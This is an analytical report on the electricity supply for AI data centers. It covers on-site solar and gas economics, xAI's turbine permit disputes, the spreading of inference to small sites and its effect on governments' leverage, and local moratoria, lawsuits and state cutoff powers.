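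The cost of solar power depends less on average sunshine than on the worst run of cloudy days, because the batteries have to last through it. A site in western Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but in the model electricity costs 21 cents per kWh at the first and 61 cents at the second. These figures assume the data center has full power in all but about 88 hours a year, or 99% of the time. Raising availability from 90% to 99% is worth about 20 cents per kWh in extra computing and usually costs less than that. Going to 99.9% is worth only about 2 cents more, which didn't cover the cost of the extra panels and batteries anywhere in the study.

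### How much the result depends on the rental price

The estimate of $2.1 billion a year depends heavily on the price of $2.40 per chip-hour. Spread over 131 MW, it comes to $16 billion per gigawatt, while Thomas puts the annual revenue of AI data centers at $10 to $12 billion per gigawatt. Microsoft agreed to pay Nebius $17.4 billion over five years for 300 MW in New Jersey, or $11.6 million per megawatt each year. At that price, a year's delay at the 131 MW site would cost $1.5 billion, or about $1.73 per chip-hour.

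Newkirk and colleagues calculated the rental price at which solar and the grid would cost the same in each location. The median was $1.61 per chip-hour, so at $1.73 solar would cost less than the grid in only a little more than half of the country. Counting only the cost of the chips, as in the earlier estimate of $7 billion per gigawatt, gives a price of about $1.05, at which the grid would cost less in most places.

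A rental price also measures revenue rather than profit. A company that hasn't yet bought its chips doesn't lose the full $2.40 when a site is late, because it hasn't spent the money and may be able to buy better chips later. However, a developer racing to release a new model may value an hour of computing well above the market price. The basic point holds at any of these values, since $1.5 billion a year is still far more than a 131 MW data center would pay for electricity, but the 85% figure is much less certain.

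The grid delays in the model are also uncertain. Newkirk and colleagues had no good data on how long large loads wait, so they used the median wait for power plants that connected between 2018 and 2023. A data center might wait longer, or much less if it accepts interruptible service. The study leaves out the cost of grid upgrades, which favors the grid, and assumes that builders can acquire land without delay, which favors solar. It also assumes that suppliers can provide all the DC equipment, although some of the protective devices aren't yet on the market.

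The model covers only training, which draws fairly steady power for months. A training run can save its progress and resume after an outage, but inference has to run when customers send requests. Losing full power for 88 hours, many of them probably in the same cloudy week, would therefore be a serious problem for inference unless the company could send requests to another data center.

### xAI's turbines in Memphis

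The best-known on-site power plants are the gas generators that let xAI open Colossus 1, its 140 MW data center in Memphis, in 122 days in 2024. By the study's measure, opening an H100 data center of that size a year earlier would add about $2.2 billion worth of computing. xAI later added batteries from Tesla, another of Musk's companies, because the power draw of AI training can jump faster than a gas generator can respond. By mid-2026, Thomas had counted about 1.5 GW of gas turbines at Colossus 1 and its successor, Colossus 2.

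The turbines at Colossus 1 reportedly lacked pollution controls, according to Ostrovsky. In a 2025 analysis for *TIME*, University of Tennessee researchers found that levels of nitrogen dioxide, a gas that can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in nearby neighborhoods after the turbines arrived. The turbines are a likely cause because they emit nitrogen dioxide, though the timing doesn't rule out other sources. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, and other groups appealed the Memphis turbines' permit in 2025, arguing that the health department had misclassified the turbines, according to People of Color in Tech (2026).

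The turbines for Colossus 2 are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where xAI began running 18 of them in the summer of 2025. Mississippi doesn't require an air permit for mobile generators that operate for less than a year. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that represents the NAACP, says the US Environmental Protection Agency has ruled that such turbines do need permits. The state granted xAI a permit in March 2026 (Wittenberg, 2026, *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*). The permit allows 41 turbines, and the NAACP and two other groups appealed it in April, according to the Southern Environmental Law Center's *Groups appeal air permit for xAI’s personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026).

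Five days later the NAACP sued xAI in federal court for running 27 turbines without the required permits. It asked for penalties of up to $124,400 per day of violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026). In June the US Justice Department took xAI's side. By then the company had 57 turbines in Southaven, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026), and residents had filed a separate lawsuit over the noise.

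The fines alone are unlikely to deter anyone. At $2.40 per chip-hour, the study's 131 MW data center produces $5.8 million worth of computing a day. One maximum penalty a day would take about 2% of that, and 27 penalties, one for each turbine, would total $3.4 million. Colossus 2 is much larger than the data center in the study, so the fines would take a smaller share of its output. The bigger threat to xAI is a court order to switch off the turbines, which the plaintiffs have also requested.

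### Why gas leads anyway

Builders keep choosing gas even though solar comes out ahead in the model, mainly because they don't buy the kind of gas plant that Newkirk and colleagues modeled. The study gives every gas plant a wait of three or four years and leaves out piston engines and fuel cells. xAI took four months, and Crusoe's first turbines at Abilene took 13. In the formula above, a one-year wait adds 19 cents per kWh, so gas power at 30 cents would have a speed-adjusted cost of 49 cents, well below solar's 68.

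This advantage may not last. Newkirk and colleagues expect builders to eventually use up the supply of rental turbines and spare capacity. Reports of sold-out manufacturers suggest that a company ordering small turbines now would wait two or three years for them. If so, solar will look much better than it did to xAI in 2024.

Gas also has an advantage at larger sites because, in the model, gas power gets much cheaper as the plant grows, while the price of solar power hardly changes. In eastern Colorado the two cost the same at about 30 MW, before any adjustment for speed, and above that gas is cheaper. Solar also needs a lot of land. Panels in a sunny place produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a data center that draws 105 MW needs at least 420 MW of panels. At the study's 4.17 acres per megawatt, that is about 1,750 acres, or nearly three square miles. A campus with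 a design load of 1 GW would need more than 20 square miles, all in one piece or close to it.

The 85% is a share of locations, and builders don't choose locations at random. Five states have 83% of the on-site capacity that Thomas found, and most of them produce a lot of gas or have rules that allow fast construction. Many companies also want on-site power only until they can connect to the grid. Meta's 366 MW gas plant in El Paso will serve only its data center for five years and may then connect to the local grid. Generators can become the backup supply once a data center has a grid connection, but a solar site takes 25 years to recover its high construction cost.

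Technology companies signed contracts for more than 40 GW of solar power in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis, even though Congress shortened the period in which new projects can qualify for tax credits. But a contract with a distant solar farm doesn't let a data center run at night without the grid.

### How much on-site power is coming

Little of the planned on-site generation has been built. Thomas found that the 59 data centers planned about 90 GW of their own generation, more than a quarter of all planned American data center capacity. About 2 GW was operating in mid-2026, nearly all of it at xAI's sites and Abilene. Another 1% or so was under construction, 36% had permits, and 60% existed only as announcements or early plans. An earlier edition, Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, counted 56 GW in February, roughly 30% of planned capacity at the time. On-site plans have grown quickly since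 then, but plans for data centers that use the grid seem to have grown even faster.

Other counts differ because they define on-site power differently. In August 2026, Martos counted 189 GW of planned American gas plants for data centers, nearly double the total six months earlier, with 16.9 GW under construction. That count includes plants that mainly serve a data center, even if they aren't behind its meter. More than half of the data center projects in it have no named manufacturer for their turbines or engines, which suggests that many haven't ordered any yet. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, found 114 GW of planned on-site gas power worldwide and only 2 GW in operation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026).

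Permits and fuel supply can also delay a builder that already has its equipment. New Mexico blocked a gas pipeline meant for Project Jupiter, and Nebius has struggled to get an air permit for the New Jersey site that will serve Microsoft. Thomas expects about 3 GW of on-site power to be running by the end of 2026, and between 5 and 13 GW a year later.

By comparison, Smith and colleagues' projections imply that American data centers need about 17 GW of new connections a year. On-site plants could therefore supply between an eighth and more than half of the growth in 2027. Goldman Sachs expects them to meet a quarter to a third of demand growth through 2030, according to CoStar's *Batteries, on-site power plants may accelerate launch of new data centers* (2026). Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Bottleneck* (2026) cites a Bloom Energy survey suggesting that a third of American data centers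 could run entirely on their own power by 2030. That estimate seems too high, and Bloom has a commercial interest in it because it sells on-site power equipment.

### Buying the energy company

A few technology companies have gone beyond buying equipment. In December 2025 Alphabet, Google's parent company, agreed to buy Intersect, which develops power plants and data centers side by side, for $4.75 billion in cash plus its debt. The cash price is well under 1% of the $770 billion that the big cloud companies were on course to spend in 2026. Alphabet would get projects already under way and staff who know how to find land, obtain permits and build power plants. It would also keep the profit that an outside power company could have charged. But buying an energy developer doesn't produce more turbines, so it helps the buyer more than the industry.

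Most companies still prefer contracts. Williams, a gas pipeline company, is building a 350 MW plant in Bowling Green, Ohio, for Meta under a ten-year agreement. Thomas reports that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have signed leases for more than 10 GW of capacity with on-site power. A developer that leases avoids the utility's queue but depends on a landlord and whoever owns the generators. The option of on-site power also limits what a utility or host could charge for a grid connection, but only for companies that can get the equipment in time.

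## Moving inference to places with spare power

A company that can't get 1,000 MW in one place may be able to get 25 MW in each of forty places. This can work for inference because customers' requests are mostly independent, so separate data centers can answer them. Training is harder to split because the chips constantly exchange results. If most AI computing becomes inference, developers may need fewer huge power supplies, and whoever controls one would have less leverage.

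### Ord's argument

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made this case in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, a February 2025 essay. At the time, staff at leading developers were reporting only modest gains from larger training runs, while OpenAI's o1 model did better the longer it reasoned before answering. Ord asked what would follow if developers put most of their additional computing into running models for customers, which he calls inference at deployment.

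Ord reasoned that developers could spread inference over many locations, so they would not need to find a huge amount of power in one place. Some people had hoped that governments could gain influence over AI developers by offering faster approval of power plants. Ord thought a shift to inference might weaken that offer. It would also make it harder for governments to track frontier models by watching the largest data centers.

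The argument applies to power demand in one place, and total demand could still rise. By the essay's rule of thumb, using ten times as much computing for inference improves a model about as much as using five times as much for training, but each answer then takes roughly ten times the electricity.

*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), published by the research organization GovAI in October, is more cautious about electricity, saying that inference would "alleviate" some bottlenecks, whereas Ord wrote in February that it "could avoid" the power bottleneck. The report leaves out the earlier offer of faster power approvals and refers more generally to governments that monitor and shape infrastructure projects. But it lists more policies that might become less effective, including export controls on chips and rules that require cloud companies to know their customers, because many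 more companies can supply inference than can host a large training run.

Both versions depend on new computing going mainly to customers, but research and training still took about half of OpenAI's computing in 2025.

### Where developers are putting inference

AI developers are now looking for small sites. 李, in *OpenAI、Anthropic开始“抢小单”！AI算力争夺转向20–30MW小型数据中心*, cites a September 2026 CNBC report that Anthropic had sought data centers of 20 to 30 MW in Britain and the Nordic countries, and that OpenAI was looking for similar ones in the Nordics. Both companies were also reportedly in talks about American sites. An analyst at Structure Research said that a few megawatts at a site that already has power are often easier to get than a large block at a new one. Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, describes the small sites as a source of capacity while the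 giant projects are being built.

The chipmaker SambaNova is selling air-cooled inference racks for existing telecom and shared data centers, and cites construction delays elsewhere as a reason to buy them (Anthony, 2026, *AI data centers delays push inference chips into existing sites*). Bashir and colleagues say inference sites are typically 10 to 30 MW, although a table in their paper gives hundreds of megawatts.

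The small deals still provide little capacity compared with the largest projects. The same CNBC report mentions plans for another 3 GW of Stargate capacity in Georgia and 8 GW in Ohio. Matching that 11 GW would take 440 sites of 25 MW each. Anthropic has agreed to rent about 460 MW at the Monarch campus in West Virginia, where Google and Microsoft had also been in talks for capacity, according to Semafor's *Google and Microsoft were in talks for Nscale compute deal*. Some deals fall in between. By June 2026 Anthropic had signed more than a dozen preliminary leases for American data centers totaling just over 1 GW, according to The Star's *Anthropic pursues data center leases, seeks financial backing from Google* (2026). That averages about 80 MW per lease.

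Developers use the biggest sites for inference. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying $1.25 billion a month to use Colossus 1 and 2, and that it raised its customers' usage limits shortly after signing the deal. Large sites let a developer switch chips between training and inference as its needs change, which scattered sites do less well. But a gigawatt campus may also do a lot of training, so its size doesn't prove that inference needs such a large site.

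Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* that AI data centers are more clustered than older ones, which companies placed near their users. They project that fewer than ten regions will account for nearly two-thirds of the electricity demand from six large technology companies' AI data centers in 2030. They used language models to extract companies' plans from reports and news articles, a method that probably favors large, well-publicized projects. Even so, it's hard to find evidence that inference has started to break up the big clusters, and for now small sites add to the gigawatt campuses instead of replacing them.

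### How much power small sites can find

The nonprofit research institute EPRI, Nvidia and two other companies plan to build data centers of 5 to 20 MW beside substations with spare capacity. They aimed to have at least five pilot sites by the end of 2026, according to Edge Infrastructure Review's *AI inference moves closer to the grid*. A later summary by daily.dev describes a pilot fleet of about 25 sites, which would total 125 to 500 MW.

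An EPRI director said that the substations his team examined had about 5 MW to spare on average and 20 MW at most, according to AI Nexus Daily's *Your Next AI Query May Travel Where the Power Is* (2026). Replacing a 1 GW campus would take about 200 average substations. That is possible in a country as large as the United States, but it would require about 200 buildings, 200 fiber connections and many local permits.

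Spreading the load helps places that would otherwise host a large site. In a simulation in *Certificates without Electrons?* (2026), moving inference from large data centers to small ones near cities cut the added demand in one grid zone from 162 MW to 4 MW. But small data centers can still overload local equipment. *There's a catch with smaller AI data centers* (Lorica, 2026) cites a model of San Francisco in which two sites totaling 11 MW exceeded a transformer's capacity. In another model, a 25 MW site near Houston had plenty of spare power at night but almost none on summer afternoons.

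Small sites may still fall under the rules for large loads. Lorica reports that half of 55 utility pricing plans set the threshold for a large customer at 25 MW or less. In PJM, a rule approved in October 2026 counts related facilities within a mile of each other as one if together they reach 50 MW.

Wind farms are another source of spare power. *XWind* (2026) proposes software for sending AI requests to data centers at wind farms. The paper gives a price of 2.3 to 4.5 cents per kilowatt-hour under wind contracts, compared with an American industrial average of 9.3 cents. Many large wind farms are close enough to Microsoft's data centers for a signal to make the round trip in 20 milliseconds. When the wind drops, other data centers have to take over the work.

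### What limits the location

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. Virginia and London are about 5,900 km apart, so a round trip takes at least 59 milliseconds, or about 83 if the cable is 40% longer than the direct route. With the same 40% added, a round trip from Virginia takes about 49 milliseconds to Oregon and 217 to Singapore. According to *XWind*, language models typically take between a few hundred milliseconds and several seconds to produce their first token. The rest of the reply then arrives as a stream, so distance adds this delay only once, at the start.

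The table below compares the Virginia–London delay with the response times that *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (Luo and Yang, 2026) assumes for different tasks. It uses the longest time and the largest number of exchanges in each of the paper's ranges.

| Task | Time allowed | Exchanges | Time in transit | Share of time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive chat or voice | 0.3 seconds | 2 | 0.17 seconds | 55% |
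| Ordinary online question | 1.5 seconds | 3 | 0.25 seconds | 17% |
| Background agent | 60 seconds | 10 | 0.83 seconds | 1.4% |

In a voice conversation, the listener notices every pause, and a trip across the Atlantic can use up most of the time available for a reply. A coding agent that makes 500 requests in an hour would spend about 42 seconds waiting for data to cross the network, which its user probably wouldn't notice.

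Moving an agent in the middle of a task is harder. Its earlier work is stored in the KV cache at one data center, so a new site would have to receive a copy of the cache or reprocess the whole context. By the earlier estimate, processing a request with 128,000 input tokens from scratch takes about 5 Wh, nearly half of what an entire 20-request session uses with caching.

Small data centers have enough memory to run large models, though very small machines do not. Kimi K2.6's parameters would fill most of the memory of four Nvidia H200 chips, and a 5 MW site has room for about 25 racks of 72 newer chips each.

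Keeping those racks busy is harder. In the earlier example, a rack worked most efficiently with 869 customers at once, all using the same model. A developer that offers several models needs enough customers for each of them at every site. A site that serves only nearby users also gets little work at night, unless it takes requests from other time zones or jobs that can wait.

The law often requires banks, hospitals and government agencies to keep data within a particular country, which prevents them from moving inference on that data abroad even if power is cheaper there.

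Security is another reason to limit the number of sites. Each site needs a copy of the model's weights (its parameters), and stealing one copy is enough to get the whole model. Ord argues that stolen weights are somewhat less valuable if the model performs well only with a lot of inference computing, since the thief has to pay for that too. But that cost wouldn't stop someone who wants only a few answers, such as instructions for a biological weapon. Developers therefore have good reason to keep their most capable models out of buildings they share with other companies.

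### A model of relocatable demand

Luo and Yang built a simulation to study how much inference would move if operators took electricity prices and carbon emissions into account. It has ten locations, including Virginia, Oregon, London, Singapore and São Paulo. For each hour, the model takes the requests arriving in each region and rules out any location that would respond too slowly:

total delay = user to nearest service point + (exchanges × delay to the data center) + waiting time + computing time

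From the remaining locations, it chooses the one with the lowest combined score for electricity cost, carbon emissions, delay and the cost of moving. The cost of moving includes network charges and the work of rebuilding a lost cache. Each location has limited capacity, so the one with the lowest score can't take everything.

In the main scenario, 98.6% of interactive work and about 78% of ordinary online questions stay local. 69% of background agent work and 79% of batch work go to places chosen mainly for their energy. Overall, 38% of inference, measured by energy use, leaves its home region. Electricity costs fall by 9.9% and carbon emissions by 7.4%.

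Allowing slower responses lets more work move, but beyond a certain point it saves little extra money. About 23% of demand moves under the tightest time limits and about 51% under the loosest, but tight and moderate limits already cut costs by 8 to 10%. Moving work to nearby places brings most of the benefit. If moving costs more than in the main scenario, the share of demand that moves falls to 29% and the saving to 7.8%.

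These percentages come from a simulation and don't measure how much real inference could move. Luo and Yang used published network charges and measured delays between Microsoft's data center regions, but they assumed the mix of tasks and the capacity of each location, and estimated some of the electricity prices. They also left out data residency laws. Better data would probably still show a difference between voice and batch work, but the 38% figure might change.

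The savings are also small compared with the cost of the hardware. By the earlier estimates, a 10% saving on a gigawatt's electricity is worth about $70 million a year, while the chips cost about $7 billion. Getting power a month earlier is worth over $500 million, which is a much better reason to move. The simulation leaves out this benefit because all its locations already have chips and power.

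### Choosing a site and rerouting requests

Luo and Yang distinguish between deciding where to build and deciding where to send each request. A developer that hasn't yet installed its chips can put them wherever it finds power. Once the chips are installed, sending requests elsewhere helps only if the other site has spare chips.

Suppose a developer has N equal sites, each running at a share u of its capacity. If one site loses power, the others can take over all its work only if:

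u ≤ 1 − 1/N

If a fleet is split evenly between two sites and must withstand the loss of either, each can normally run at no more than 50%, so half of the chips sit idle. With forty sites, each can run at 97.5%, and keeping the other 2.5% of the chips in reserve costs about $175 million a year for a 1 GW fleet. This advantage depends on the sites not all failing together. A heat wave can strain every substation in a region on the same afternoon, and the spare chips are then needed in another region.

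The software for moving inference between sites is already good enough. Google has routed requests between American and European clusters with less than 1% overhead, according to Lorica. The EPRI project expects to reroute work only about 0.1% of the time, or nine hours a year. Finding spare chips is harder in 2026, when AWS is largely sold out and Google has told investors that it faces supply constraints. A developer can free up chips by pausing research or batch jobs, but it then loses that work.

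### Inference during training

Training also uses inference. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful attempts more likely. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much computing for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for the initial training on text.

No customer is waiting for these attempts, so distance matters even less than it does for a background agent. But the chips that make the attempts need the updated model regularly. Sending the 500 gigabytes of a model like Kimi K2.6 over a link of 25 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. That delay is acceptable if each round of attempts lasts an hour, but a serious obstacle if it lasts a minute. Developers may therefore keep much of this inference close to the training cluster, even though other inference could go elsewhere. Generating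 text to train a later model is easier to move because it doesn't need constant updates.

Training may also become less tied to one place. Lorica reports that the company Core Automation trained a model of about 32 billion parameters at American and Asian sites 9,000 miles apart, over a 25-gigabit link. The sites exchanged updates less often than usual, and the model was slightly better than the company's baseline. Another experiment, across three supercomputers, produced a worse model than training in one place. If the first result holds for much larger models, Ord's argument would apply to training as well.

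### Data centers in orbit

Some companies want to avoid the grid altogether by putting data centers in space, where solar panels in a suitable orbit get almost constant sunlight. The startup Starcloud launched a satellite with an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025. That month Google said it planned to launch two test satellites by early 2027, and in January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. These experiments and plans won't relieve the present shortage. A 1 GW data center in orbit would need about 2.5 square kilometers of solar panels at 30% efficiency, as well as large radiators, since there is no air or water to carry heat away. Repairs would be very difficult. The owner would also still depend on a government for permission to launch and to use radio frequencies.

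### What mobility does to a host's leverage

Before construction, a host can expect to win concessions worth no more than the extra cost and delay of building at the next-best site. If it asks for more, it risks losing the project. Many places can host a 25 MW inference site, but far fewer can host a 1 GW campus, so companies planning such campuses still value an offer of fast approval. Ord's February argument therefore describes a possible future better than it describes 2026.

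After construction, the amount of work a host can stop depends heavily on the number of sites. Suppose a developer has 1,000 MW of capacity and uses 900 MW of it. If everything is on one campus, its host can stop all 900 MW. If the capacity is spread over forty 25 MW sites with different hosts, as many as four hosts could cut off their sites and the remaining sites would have room for all the work. Ten hosts acting together would stop 150 MW, and twenty would stop 400 MW.

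This example assumes that any site can do any of the work. If a country's law requires hospital data to stay there, foreign sites can't take over the work that uses it, and the country keeps its leverage over that work. Voice services need data centers fairly close to their users, so a group of neighboring countries has more leverage over these services than any one of the countries has alone.

If a developer spreads inference across forty sites in one country, the national government can still apply one condition to all of them. A state regulator or grid operator can do something similar across its own territory. Spreading out inference therefore mainly reduces the leverage of towns and individual utilities. To escape a national rule, a developer has to move the work abroad, where it needs chips, power and another government's permission.

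## Governments that can permit, delay or cut off data centers

To build a data center in the United States, a company needs permission from several bodies with different jobs, and any one of them can usually stop the project at that site.

| Who decides | What they control | How they can stop a data center |
|---|---|---|
| City council or county board | Zoning, building permits, sometimes water | Refuse to rezone the land, or ban data centers |
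| State utility commission | Electricity rates, special contracts, major power lines | Reject the contract or a line the site depends on |
| State environmental agency | Air and water permits | Refuse a permit for generators or for taking water |
| Governor and legislature | State law, tax breaks, instructions to agencies | Impose a moratorium, or end a tax break the project needs |
| Federal government | Interstate transmission, federal land, some environmental permits | Refuse a federal permit, or pass a national moratorium |

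Each government body can act only within its own authority. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing the site of Project Blue, a planned data center campus whose developer wanted city water. The vote denied the project that water, but the site lay outside the city, so the developer kept it and switched to a cooling system that needs little water. In December the state utility commission approved the project's electricity contract.

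### How many projects have failed

At least $260 billion of planned American data centers fell through after local opposition in the first nine months of 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). About half of that came in the third quarter. Relae, a climate company formerly called Carbon Direct, counted 16 cancellations in that quarter, up from seven a year earlier, according to Johnson's *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled* (2026). Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, also counts projects that opponents have only delayed. Its 2025 total comes from Fortune (2026), and its 2026 totals come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

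| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Projects | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap | July–September 2026 | Canceled | Not given | About $130 billion |
| Relae | July–September 2026 | Canceled | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | All of 2025 | Blocked or delayed | 48 | $156 billion |
| Data Center Watch | January–March 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | April–June 2026 | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |

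Heatmap's total for the third quarter is twice Relae's, so the two must differ over which projects to include or what each would have cost. Heatmap thinks its figure is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But some of these projects might have failed even without local opposition, for lack of power, tenants or money. According to McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026), local governments formally denied seven of Relae's 16 projects and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. The role of local opposition is hardest to judge in the withdrawals.

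The dollar figures are also hard to convert into megawatts. At Huang's $50 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion would pay for about 5 GW. But announced investments often leave out the chips. The five data centers for Anthropic's chips cost about $15.2 billion for 1.43 GW, a rate at which $260 billion would pay for almost 25 GW. The United States needs about 17 GW of new connections a year, so the lost projects equal between about four months and a year and a half of growth.

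That would be a severe loss if nothing replaced them, but developers have proposed far more than they can build. Thomas's figures imply that American plans total roughly 350 GW. In January 2026, opponents were contesting 99 of 770 planned data centers, according to Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* (2026), and about 40% of projects that face sustained opposition end in cancellation. By October, Heatmap put the share at about half. Organized resistance is therefore a serious risk for an individual developer, but its effect on the industry depends more on how many canceled projects reappear in another county, and there seems to be no reliable count of those.

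### Do data centers raise household bills?

Much of the opposition comes from people who expect to pay for the new power plants and lines. Whether their rates rise depends on what it costs to serve the data centers. Suppose a utility has yearly costs of $1 billion and sells 10 billion kWh, at an average price of 10 cents per kWh. A data center adds 1 billion kWh. If serving it costs $50 million a year, the average price falls to 9.5 cents, because the data center helps pay for the existing grid. If serving it costs $200 million, the average rises to 10.9 cents.

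Between 2019 and 2024, the first case was apparently more common. A 2025 study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consulting firm, compared American states and found that those with faster growth in electricity use tended to have lower average prices than they would otherwise have had. A 10% increase in use was associated with a reduction of about 0.6 cents per kWh. However, the average price covers all customers, so it can fall simply because large customers, who pay lower rates than households, use a larger share of the electricity.

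Unlike the utility in the example, PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants to be available when demand peaks, and every plant it selects gets the same price. When few plants are left to choose from, a little more demand can raise that price. If 5% more demand doubles it, the total cost of these payments rises by 110%, and customers whose own use hasn't changed pay twice as much toward them.

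In early 2026, PJM's independent market monitor estimated that three auctions would have cost about $23 billion less without data centers, a difference of nearly half the total cost. Spread over three years and the 67 million people in PJM's territory, that is about $115 per person a year, although businesses pay some of it. The estimate includes data centers that utilities expected but that had not yet been built, so an inflated forecast can cost households money even if the data centers never open.

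The two findings are compatible. The Berkeley data end in 2024, before the first of the expensive auctions began to affect bills in June 2025. A region with spare power plants can also gain from new customers, but PJM has no spare plants left.

The problem seems to extend beyond PJM. A newer Cornell University study, reported by Arshad in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (2026), estimated that data centers raised wholesale prices in 2025 by nearly 20% in the southern San Francisco Bay Area and almost 17% around Dallas. Wholesale power makes up 30 to 50% of a household bill, so a 17% increase would add about 5 to 8% to the bill if the utility passed it all on. Across four grids, data centers paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs tied to their growth. Voters who blame data centers for their bills are right in some places, though utilities also have other rising costs, such as replacing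 old lines.

### Moratoria and lawsuits

A moratorium stops new approvals for a set period, usually so that officials can write rules. In September 2026 the board of Loudoun County, the center of northern Virginia's data center market, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried with DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Many other places have adopted moratoriums before anyone applied. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one in Independence County, Arkansas, that lasts through 2031. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center in a neighboring town across the state line, apparently because officials expect a developer turned away by one town to try the next.

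New York has imposed a one-year moratorium on new hyperscale data centers, the largest kind. According to Data Center Watch, legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoria in early 2026, and Maine came within a single House vote of enacting one.

Developers have begun to fight back and won some early wins, according to TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* (2026). A landowner can argue that a moratorium takes the value of land without compensation, or that it treats data centers arbitrarily compared with similar businesses. The first argument is hard to win against a temporary pause, because the US Supreme Court held in 2002 that a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically entitle owners to compensation. Permanent bans are more vulnerable to legal challenge, especially in states like Pennsylvania, where municipalities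 must allow every lawful use of land somewhere in their territory.

A developer can overcome local opposition by suing, even if no court rules on the case. Fortune reports that construction of a $16 billion data center in Saline, Michigan, began weeks after a local vote against it. The developer had sued the township, alleging unlawful exclusion. Facing the cost of a long defense, the township settled for about $14 million for fire departments, farmland and other local purposes, which is less than 0.1% of the project's cost.

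### The Texas pause

Texas regulates its own main grid. In June 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told the state's utility commission to make data centers pay the full cost of the electric infrastructure they need (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). On August 3, he ordered the commission and ERCOT, the state's main grid operator, to audit data centers seeking connections before letting any more move forward. At the time, ERCOT had connection requests totaling 474 GW, more than five times its record peak demand.

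The order was less drastic than it sounded. The audit covered 250 to 300 projects totaling about 200 GW, and ERCOT had already planned much of the checking, as Cobler reports in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (2026). The law firm Gibson Dunn notes in *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026) that the order wasn't a moratorium on development, and that ERCOT hadn't asked to postpone its April 2027 deadline for study results. A project that gave false information or didn't answer would lose its place in the current round of studies.

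BloombergNEF estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 GW and cost projects up to $15 billion, according to Patel's *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026). That is $0.3 billion per gigawatt, far less than the roughly $2.6 billion per gigawatt that would be wasted, by the earlier estimate, if chips sat idle from August until mid-December. BloombergNEF therefore probably assumed that few of these projects had chips waiting. A pause costs a data center much more when it is nearly ready than when it is still years from opening.

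ERCOT expected the first projects to move forward in mid-December, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. Texas environmental regulators had already resumed reviewing data center permits by November 18, Rains reports in *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* (2026).

### The November 2026 elections

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, the most ever, according to Montminy's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). They sided against data centers in 40. In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury banned data centers that use more than 25 MW, while Granville, Piqua and three other towns banned them entirely, as Trapnell reports in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026). The 25 MW bans would still allow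 the small inference sites that EPRI and Nvidia plan to build beside substations.

These votes don't represent the whole country, since measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organized. Some of the Illinois measures were also only advisory. But opposition is broad, with 61% of adults against new data centers in their area in a University of Pennsylvania survey that summer, Arshad reports.

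The newly elected officials may matter more than the local measures. Gina Hinojosa, elected governor of Texas, had urged Governor Abbott during the campaign to impose a moratorium on data centers until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026). The legislature meets in January 2027, and the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) expects the utility commission to ask it for wider powers over data centers. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat in Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centers, which researchers expect to cost up to $3.3 billion.

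Democrats also won both houses of Congress, and some of their leaders in the House have called for a national moratorium, according to the planning news site that published McLaren's article. A law imposing one would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and his administration has been trying to speed up data center construction. It is unclear how many candidates won because of data centers. In September, Data Center Watch found limited evidence that the issue consistently decides elections.

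### Cutting off a running data center

A government's strongest threat against a running data center is to cut its electricity. Texas Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, covers customers of 75 MW or more. Those that connect after 2025 must have equipment that lets the utility cut their supply when the grid operator, ERCOT, is ordering blackouts because power is short. In an emergency, ERCOT can also require large customers with backup generators to switch to them or use less electricity. Hospitals and other critical services are exempt.

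Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act gives the federal energy secretary emergency power to order power plants to run and utilities to deliver electricity when a shortage threatens. Since May 2025 the secretary has used it to keep several old power plants open past their planned closing dates. During a severe winter storm in January 2026, he authorized grid operators, including ERCOT and PJM, to call on backup generators at data centers before resorting to blackouts.

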